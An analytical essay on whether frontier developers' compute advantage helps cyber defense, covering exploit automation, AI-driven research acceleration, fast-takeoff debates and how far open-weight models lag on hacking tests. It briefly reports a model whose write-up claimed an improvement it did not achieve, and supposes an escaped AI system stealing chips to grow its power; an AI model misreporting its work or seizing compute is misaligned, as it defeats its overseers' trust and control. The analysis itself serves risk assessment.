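Having a thousand times more attempts helps most on tasks that a model only occasionally gets right. On easier tasks, the small group also succeeds within a few tries, and on much harder ones, both sides usually fail.

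A model's repeated attempts at a task are seldom independent. A 30% success rate over ten tasks might mean that the model always solves three of them and never solves the other seven, so repeated attempts would gain nothing. Real cases usually fall between that extreme and full independence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on mathematics and code in which the chance of at least one right answer grew roughly as a power law in the number of samples.

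Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, thinks a model's intelligence soon limits its search for software flaws. His example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises from a combination of several harmless-looking mistakes. When he tried weaker models on it, they sometimes flagged one of the mistakes but never identified how the mistakes combine. He thinks no number of further attempts would change that.

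The developer also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) increased the number of answers per problem from 8 to 16. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 60% to 69%, but the share where the selection method picked a right answer stayed at 38%.

Even a good checker can limit the gains from extra attempts. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Then about half of the accepted answers are wrong, however many attempts the model makes. *VerifiAgent* (2025) summarizes theoretical work which found that resampling helps less and less when the checker makes mistakes, especially when it accepts wrong answers.

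Part of hacking is unusually easy to check. An exploit works if it lets the attacker do something the program should prevent, and a computer can test that automatically. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Heelan (2026) had AI agents write exploits for a flaw in a small program. Most of his challenges took the agents less than an hour, at about $30 a run. Heelan expects such work to become limited by the number of tokens a group can afford rather than the number of skilled hackers it employs.

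He is less sure about what comes after the exploit. An intruder inside a network can't try a thousand things and keep the best, because one wrong move may alert the defenders and end the operation. Defenders also have trouble checking their work, because they can confirm a flaw by exploiting it but have no such test to confirm that a large program has no flaws left.

### Do defenders win on volume?

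Joshua Saxe, who works on AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders have the advantage because they far outnumber attackers, "have far more GPUs", and control the software, which they can check with AI before releasing it. Breunig describes the contest in terms of money, saying that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will.

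If both sides have the same model, a defender who checks first can be very effective. Suppose each pass over a program has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw. After a thousand passes, the chance that the defender has missed it is about 1 in 23,000. If Sanfilippo is right that searches eventually stop finding new flaws, a defender who searches until then leaves little for an attacker with the same model to find.

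But the attacker can concentrate on one target, while the defenders must protect them all. Suppose the defenders have a thousand times the attacker's compute and 10,000 different programs to protect. If they divide their compute evenly, each program gets a tenth of what the attacker can use against a single target. The attacker may not need much compute, either. Saxe himself notes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that someone could run GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, privately on eight H200 data-center chips.

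This calculation depends on the number of different programs that need protection, not the number of machines that run them. A million companies may use the same open-source library, and one fix protects every company that installs it. Breunig therefore expects that a library many companies pay to secure will be safer than a replacement that one company writes for itself, although he admits that a popular library also attracts better-funded attackers. Software that only one hospital or water utility uses has no other users to help secure it.

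Adding up everyone's GPUs also overstates the strength of the defense, since most of those chips are busy with other work and their owners have no duty to protect strangers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists nine proposed advantages for each side. The defenders' advantages include their greater numbers, while the attackers' include being free to choose a target and needing to succeed only once. Lohn adds that small organizations can't afford large security teams or the best people. He concludes that the field is too varied to say which side AI will favor overall.

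*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) suggests that extra spending may also help less with some kinds of defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, solved 76% of a set of hacking puzzles with a budget of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with $2.10. On a defensive task, searching company records to reconstruct past break-ins, doubling its budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, scored 93.9% with the $2.10 budget, so a better model helped much more than a bigger budget on this task. However, the defensive questions are old and public, so some models may have learned the answers in training. The experiment also provides little evidence about finding flaws before release, where Saxe's argument is most convincing.

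### Can a compute lead become a growing capability lead?

The leader could use its spare compute to run AIs that research and design a better model than the one both sides have. The better model would do more research with the same chips, which would lead to a still better model, and so on.

AI companies have begun to automate their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May. Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety. Two people had closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best attainable one in about a week, and the agents closed 97% using $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing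 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

The loop speeds up if research capacity grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarize this in a number r, where progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually fades if below. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range includes values below 1 for two of the three areas.

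The equation Chan and colleagues use can also compare developers with different amounts of compute, though they don't make that comparison themselves. In the equation, the pace of progress is proportional to research labor raised to a power λ. If λ is 0.5, because many researchers duplicate each other's work, a leader with a thousand times as many AI researchers as the small group makes progress about 32 times faster at first. If r is 1 or more, the ratio between the leader's software quality and the small group's then keeps growing, as long as the small group can't copy the leader's methods or model. If r is below 1, the ratio grows for a while and levels off. Chan and colleagues' average for λ is 1.4, which would make the leader almost 16,000 times faster. That isn't believable, and it shows how poorly the historical data suit this question. They warn that some apparent gains from research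 labor may really have come from the rapid growth of compute over the same years.

A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so millions of AI researchers would be left waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, where a value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other. One version of their model gave 2.58. Another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies and on a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute. METR (2026), in a note on a later paper that Whitfill and Wu helped write, lists several possible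 bottlenecks but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of experiments would slow both the leader and a small group, but the leader can run more of them, so the shortage is less of an objection in this contest than it seems. At the lifetime estimate, the developer with 100,000 data-center chips could in principle do more than 800 full training runs in the month that the group with 1,400 gaming cards needs for one. The leader loses this advantage if it makes every run a thousand times larger, so it has to choose between training bigger models and testing more ideas.

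A limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would hurt the leader more than the small group. Trammell argues that such a limit exists at any given time and that standard models leave it out. If only 20,000 AI researchers can work on a problem without getting in each other's way, the small group already has enough, and the leader's other 20 million add nothing. Better tools for dividing up work would raise the limit. Trammell expects explosive progress to remain possible if these tools improve fast enough, but hardly anyone has measured how fast they improve.

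## Who would have the efficient algorithm first?

Extra compute gives a frontier developer its usual lead only if its algorithm is as good as everyone else's. A small group with a thousandth of the developer's chips catches up if its method needs 1,000 times less compute, and is ahead if its method needs 10,000 times less. Whether the developer leads, and for how long, depends on who finds the efficient algorithm first and how quickly others learn it.

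### Three orders of discovery

The best case for defense is that the frontier developer finds the algorithm and keeps it secret. It then has both the better method and the most chips. If each advantage is a thousandfold, a small group using the old method would need a million times its budget to match the developer's training runs. The lead lasts until someone leaks or rediscovers the algorithm and newcomers get it working. The developer can use that time to find out what a human-level system is able to attack before anyone else has one. It can also give up some of its lead to test each version carefully, though Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects this to gain it months at best, and only with excellent secrecy.

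If the discoverer publishes the algorithm, everyone can start on the same day. At the lifetime estimate of training compute, the developer with 100,000 data-center chips might have a human-level system within days, and the group with 1,400 gaming cards about a month later. After that, the developer's lasting advantage would come from larger training runs and more copies. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Some groups would start later because a published method can go unnoticed. A small group that saw its value early could lead for a while.

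The third possibility is that a small group finds the algorithm and keeps it secret. Its lead may end soon after the secret gets out, because the world already has far more chips than the new method needs, a surplus called a compute overhang. Suppose the group with 1,400 gaming cards trains systems for six months before the method leaks. The large developer, with nearly 900 times the computing power, could repeat all of that training in about five hours at full speed. But writing and debugging the software would probably take weeks or months. It could take longer if the algorithm runs badly on today's chips, a possibility one commenter on Byrnes's post raised.

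The overhang can help the small group too, because the group can rent chips and a system good at hacking could steal them. Byrnes worries that the first system to steal some chips would use them to get better at stealing more. If so, a few months might be enough for a small group, or a system that has escaped its control, to build a lead the large developer can't reverse.

### A brain in a box in a basement

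"Brain in a box in a basement" is an old name for the idea that a small team with little hardware could build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularized it. Byrnes says most AI safety researchers now consider the idea extremely unlikely or already disproved, but he expects something close to it.

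Byrnes thinks the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs more or less one learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and that someone will eventually find. In 2025 he guessed that the discovery was 5 to 25 years away.

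He expects the discovery to come from researchers who test new ideas on toy problems and post the results online. Their work would attract little attention until it could do something language models can't, which would happen only when it was nearly finished. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go, whereas language models become useful quickly by imitating human text. AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it.

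Byrnes therefore guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive brain-like system from superintelligence. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects this progress to take two years at most, and a single training run might pass both points in the same week. If he is right, a frontier developer that waited for impressive results before taking an interest would have little time to catch up.

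### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against sudden jumps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. He argues that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would still be valuable enough to change the world. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that technology has usually developed this way, and that even the Industrial Revolution looks like a smooth curve in Britain's economic output.

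Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to brain-like AI in the comments under Byrnes's post. He expects early versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. He thinks developers would combine these early versions with language models, and that they would first become useful on very large clusters. He expects somebody to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

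The costs favor the frontier developer in this scenario. A thousand times the lifetime estimate is 3e26 FLOP, a little less than Grok 4 used, and would cost about $330 million on rented H100s. A small group would have to wait for the method to become cheaper, which would take three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year. Until then, the developer could use the algorithm and the small group could not, even if the developer had published every detail.

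Greenblatt put the chance of a true basement scenario at about 3%. In this scenario, a team with less compute than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. He thought it more likely, at about 10%, that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI can do all AI research. So he mainly doubts that a small team would make such a jump on so little hardware.

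Another commenter argued that evolution changes a design in small steps and keeps a change only if it helps. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should also be useful. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, researchers who copy the brain needn't follow the order in which it evolved, so a partial copy may not work.

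Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he says the bad versions won't do anything that language models can't already do. Progress after that would be slow only if a major obstacle remained, and he can't think of one that would leave a system impressive but far from superintelligent. He also expects some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers to help researchers fill in the details once they understand the brain's method in outline. Language models have needed years of gradual improvement, but in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) he attributes much of that to their dependence on data and compute, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to share.

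Language models have improved a lot since this exchange, which makes it harder for a half-working alternative to stand out. That supports Byrnes's claim that the work could go unnoticed, but not his claim that so little work remains once a system does stand out. He bases that second claim mainly on the simplicity of the brain's design. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, yet developing those models still took many years.

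### Do valuable methods stay undiscovered?

One objection, which Byrnes attributes to Christiano's way of thinking, is that if a far better algorithm existed, someone should have found it by now because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they first became possible.

But he lists some exceptions. People carried suitcases for decades before anyone sold them with wheels. Baseball players got the "torpedo bat", whose thickest part is closer to the hands, only in 2025. He also mentions Bitcoin and, less confidently, nuclear chain reactions, which had to wait for advances in physics. Few people were looking for most of these, whereas AI companies employ thousands of researchers to look for better algorithms. The cortex supports his case better, because neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying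 it and still disagree about what it computes. Their failure shows that an important algorithm can remain undiscovered despite a serious search, but it gives little reason to expect a small team to find it soon.

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote in 2025, a $1 million prize for solving it had long gone unclaimed. He argued that the answer could still be simple, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. A simple learning algorithm could be just as hard to find.

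### What the developers' own models change

In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like a search engine or a programming library, and to struggle to get beyond existing human knowledge. In 2026 he still argued that these models get most of their abilities from imitation, and commenters on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* disputed how much later training changes them. Who finds the efficient algorithm first depends more on what the models can do for research than on which stage of training gave them that ability.

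AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. The chief evidence from outside the companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speedup. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

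Faster research at the large companies makes it more likely that one of them finds the algorithm first. Suppose the companies as a group and everyone else as a group have the same chance of finding it in any given month. If the companies' research then doubles in speed, their chance of being first rises from 50% to about 67%. At ten times the original speed, it rises to about 91%.

This calculation assumes that the companies are searching for the right kind of algorithm. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If those people want better language models, their agents may never try the approach that Byrnes has in mind. The agents' performance is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help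 but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models can invent a training method. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked for an improvement comparable to SDPO, a method published in January 2026 that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved none, although its write-up reported an improvement. The test covered only one invention, and both models already have successors that might do better. Still, the results suggest that in 2026 AI sped up research mainly by carrying out people's ideas.

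Small groups can use many of the same models as the large companies. At Sarı's median price for an H100, 3,000 GPU-hours cost about $12,000, so a small group can easily afford an attempt like those in the test. The large companies can make thousands of such attempts, and they also have unreleased models. But if the discovery depends on one person having an unusual idea, an outsider with a rented model may have a fair chance.

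### How long would the secret last?

An algorithm is much easier to leak than a finished model. The parameters of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while a researcher can remember the main idea of a training method and take it to the next job. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They expect unpublished advances to spread mainly through employees who change companies, but also through leaks and through researchers at other companies having the same idea.

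Companies withhold some information to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of its assessment. Outsiders often can't tell what the leading companies know. When Byrnes asked for a list of the methods that had made language models more efficient since 2019, Greenblatt answered that much of this information was proprietary and suggested a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

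DeepSeek also provides one of the clearest cases of a secret that didn't last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published its method. OpenAI was therefore the only developer with this kind of model for at most four months after releasing o1, though it had worked on the method in private for longer. Competitors could also see from o1's success which direction was worth pursuing.

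Published methods spread even faster. By October 2026, Owen and Bye could no longer run a clean test on the newest models because the models had evidently memorized the SDPO paper from January. Anyone who used one of these models had some access to the method without reading about it. But a known method can still be hard to get working. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO from memory and scored below the original. Fable 5 also scored below the original when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. A group that obtained a leaked description of an efficient general algorithm might face a similar delay.

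A broader but less direct measure is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a 16-fold or 60-fold yearly drop, depending on how one averages the data. It forecasts a drop of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A thousandfold gap would close in 2.3 years at 20-fold per year and in 1.3 years at 200-fold. These rates may be too high, since newer models have had more chance to learn the test questions. They also include the effects of public research and better data as well as the spread of secret methods, so we can't tell from them how long any one secret lasts.

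The law is unlikely to keep an algorithm secret for much longer. Byrnes recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. He doubts that governments could ever police researchers who post small experiments online.

A small group has fewer people who could leak the method, but it may want to publish for recognition or describe the work to investors. A frontier developer has more employees to watch and more rivals trying to hire them. If it uses the new system to protect others, it has to let them see some of what the system can do, and every competitor would then learn that a better method exists.

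## How far behind the frontier are cheaper and open models now?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model on their own chips and modify it, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The best open-weight models now match what the best closed models could do roughly two to seven months earlier. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and count from different dates.

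### General ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index.

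*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) provides a newer measurement. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to when the open model's weights became public. The strongest open-weight model by this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest from a US company, was 175 days behind on December 1. The lags show no steady trend when earlier flagship models are included. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

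By December 3 the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Some published lags are measured at a model's release and others up to the current date. The lag at release matters more for defense, because it is the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with a given ability.

### Hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025.

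Each model attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI graded 18 tasks as needing only a technical background, 25 as needing one to three years of security experience, 19 as needing three to ten years, and 8 as needing more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

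AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack starts from inside the network and takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled about where Opus 4.5 did, which put it almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep a long plan going.

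The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs wouldn't help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

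The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solve which tasks, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and its overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

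Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, a month after GLM-5.2 came out. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. On a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

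Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. CAISI assessed it on September 17 and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The testing company Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested, though behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

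Epoch AI's hacking index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list these scores:

| Model | Release | Score on Epoch's hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

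In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used these scores to put the lag at six to seven months. He seems to have counted up to October, when Epoch published the comparison. Counting to August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gives a lag of about four or five months, which is within AISI's range. The apparent widening since July may therefore be mostly due to the choice of end date. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

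### One model, several lags

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure, and found a shorter lag than the government institutes did.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
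| US government hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US government general tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from the length of the tasks, because small differences in reliability matter more on long ones.

Public tests can also make a trailing model look better than it is, because its developer can tune it to them or accidentally train it on the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. The scores were closer on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, at 75%, 87% and 90% respectively.

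Saturated tests, on which most models get nearly full marks, hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, may have the same problem. The business news site KrASIA reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on it, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 54.4% to 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

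AISI has had to replace tests that became too easy. It has built harder simulated networks since April, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Much of that progress would not have shown up on The Last Ones, where the best closed models already finish most runs.

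### What the dates leave out

All these lags start from the day a closed model became available or was announced, but its developer has the model earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. That delay of almost four months is as long as the average lag of open-weight models. A frontier developer therefore has more time to protect its own systems than the published lags imply, while a hospital that has to wait for the public release does not.

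Lags measured at each open-weight release also leave out abilities that no open-weight model has reached. In October, about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no open-weight model had matched its score on Epoch's hacking index, so the lag for that level of ability was still growing. AISI warned in July that its figure of 4 to 7 months was not a forecast of how soon open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

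Other biases can make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. People who download a model can also keep improving it for months after testing ends.

Because the top score rises in jumps as new models come out, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's general index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months earlier. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, its lag would have risen from about five months to more than eight. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a two-point difference means little, and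 the published lags are more reliable as a range than as exact figures.

A lag of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when the frontier is moving faster. Lyptus Research's study of hacking tasks put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind closed models, according to 4o4-ai's summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark. Lyptus's doubling time for the length of task the best models can handle is also 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could.

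### How followers catch up

Followers do a lot of training themselves. Z.ai writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. GLM-5.3 came about two months after GLM-5.2 and more than doubled that model's scores on exploit-writing tests. Z.ai adds that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. These are the company's own statements, but they suggest that a follower can gain a lot of hacking ability without paying for a new base model.

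Published methods, such as DeepSeek's for R1, help too. According to TechInformed, Moonshot published a technical report along with Kimi K3's weights. But it's hard to show how much such reports have improved any later model.

Followers can also distill a leader's model, and Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's hacking results support such allegations. A model that learned mainly from another model's answers might well be weakest at tasks that model refuses, such as writing exploits. But a model could have the same weakness because its developer spent less on training for those tasks, so the results don't establish whether Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model.

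Stealing a frontier model's parameters would be the fastest way to catch up, but the studies by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI don't attribute any of open-weight models' progress to theft. This is only weak evidence that theft is rare, because a thief who wanted to use a model for attacks would have no reason to publish it or submit it for testing.

Free release by well-equipped companies is the best-documented route, because anyone can check that the weights are available. Amazon released Ergo, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch's index. A company that releases weights can choose how far its open model trails its best closed one.

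### Downloading a model and training one

The companies behind the leading open-weight models are much richer than the small groups in the cheap-AGI scenario. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, its leading model of January 2026, with 5.8e24 FLOP. Renting H100s for that run would cost about $16 million at the November 2026 price if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The run used about 19 times the lifetime estimate of the compute needed for AGI.

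Kimi K2.5 nevertheless used far less compute than some of the models it caught up with. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index less than seven months later, with about 86 times less training compute. By the lag formula, closing an 86-fold gap should take almost two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year. Grok 4 seems to have been inefficient, since Epoch estimates that GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of its compute. Followers also save compute by learning from the leaders. Both ratios are rough because Epoch describes its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

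A small group that downloads one of these models may still struggle to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is too much for the memory of the eight H200 chips that can run GLM-5.2. But a group can rent a larger machine for the hours it needs, or pay a company that hosts the model.

The measured lag of two to seven months therefore reflects how quickly abilities spread once well-funded companies have copied them and given the results away, not how long a small group would need to train such a model itself. At today's costs, that could take several years.

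These companies currently decide when everyone else gets the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, made Qwen 3.6 Plus available only through its own service. If these companies all stopped releasing weights, small groups would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones until they could train or steal them. A government that wanted this would need to persuade only a few companies, though most of them are in China.

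Cheap training would remove this point of control. Once an efficient general algorithm was public, neither a company's delay nor a government's ban on releasing weights would stop a group that could afford to train its own system. The group also wouldn't have to remove safeguards, because its system would have only the ones it added. Its lag would depend on how soon it learned of the method and got it working. Getting it working could take many months if the method needed careful post-training like that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3.

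Large developers behind the frontier could use the algorithm too, and some would probably keep releasing better models than a small group could train. The group could then use its own model or a downloaded one, whichever was more capable. As long as such releases continued, cheap training could shorten a small group's lag but not lengthen it.

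## How long a lead does defense need?

A lead of a few months protects people only if defenders can finish their work in that time. They have to recognize that a new ability is dangerous, find the weak points it could attack, build fixes, and get the fixes installed everywhere that matters. The lead is long enough if

lag > time to recognize + time to find + time to fix + time to install.

Defenders can install one fix while they look for the next flaw, so the sum applies to each flaw separately. The lead is long enough if it covers the important flaw with the largest sum.

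### The four steps

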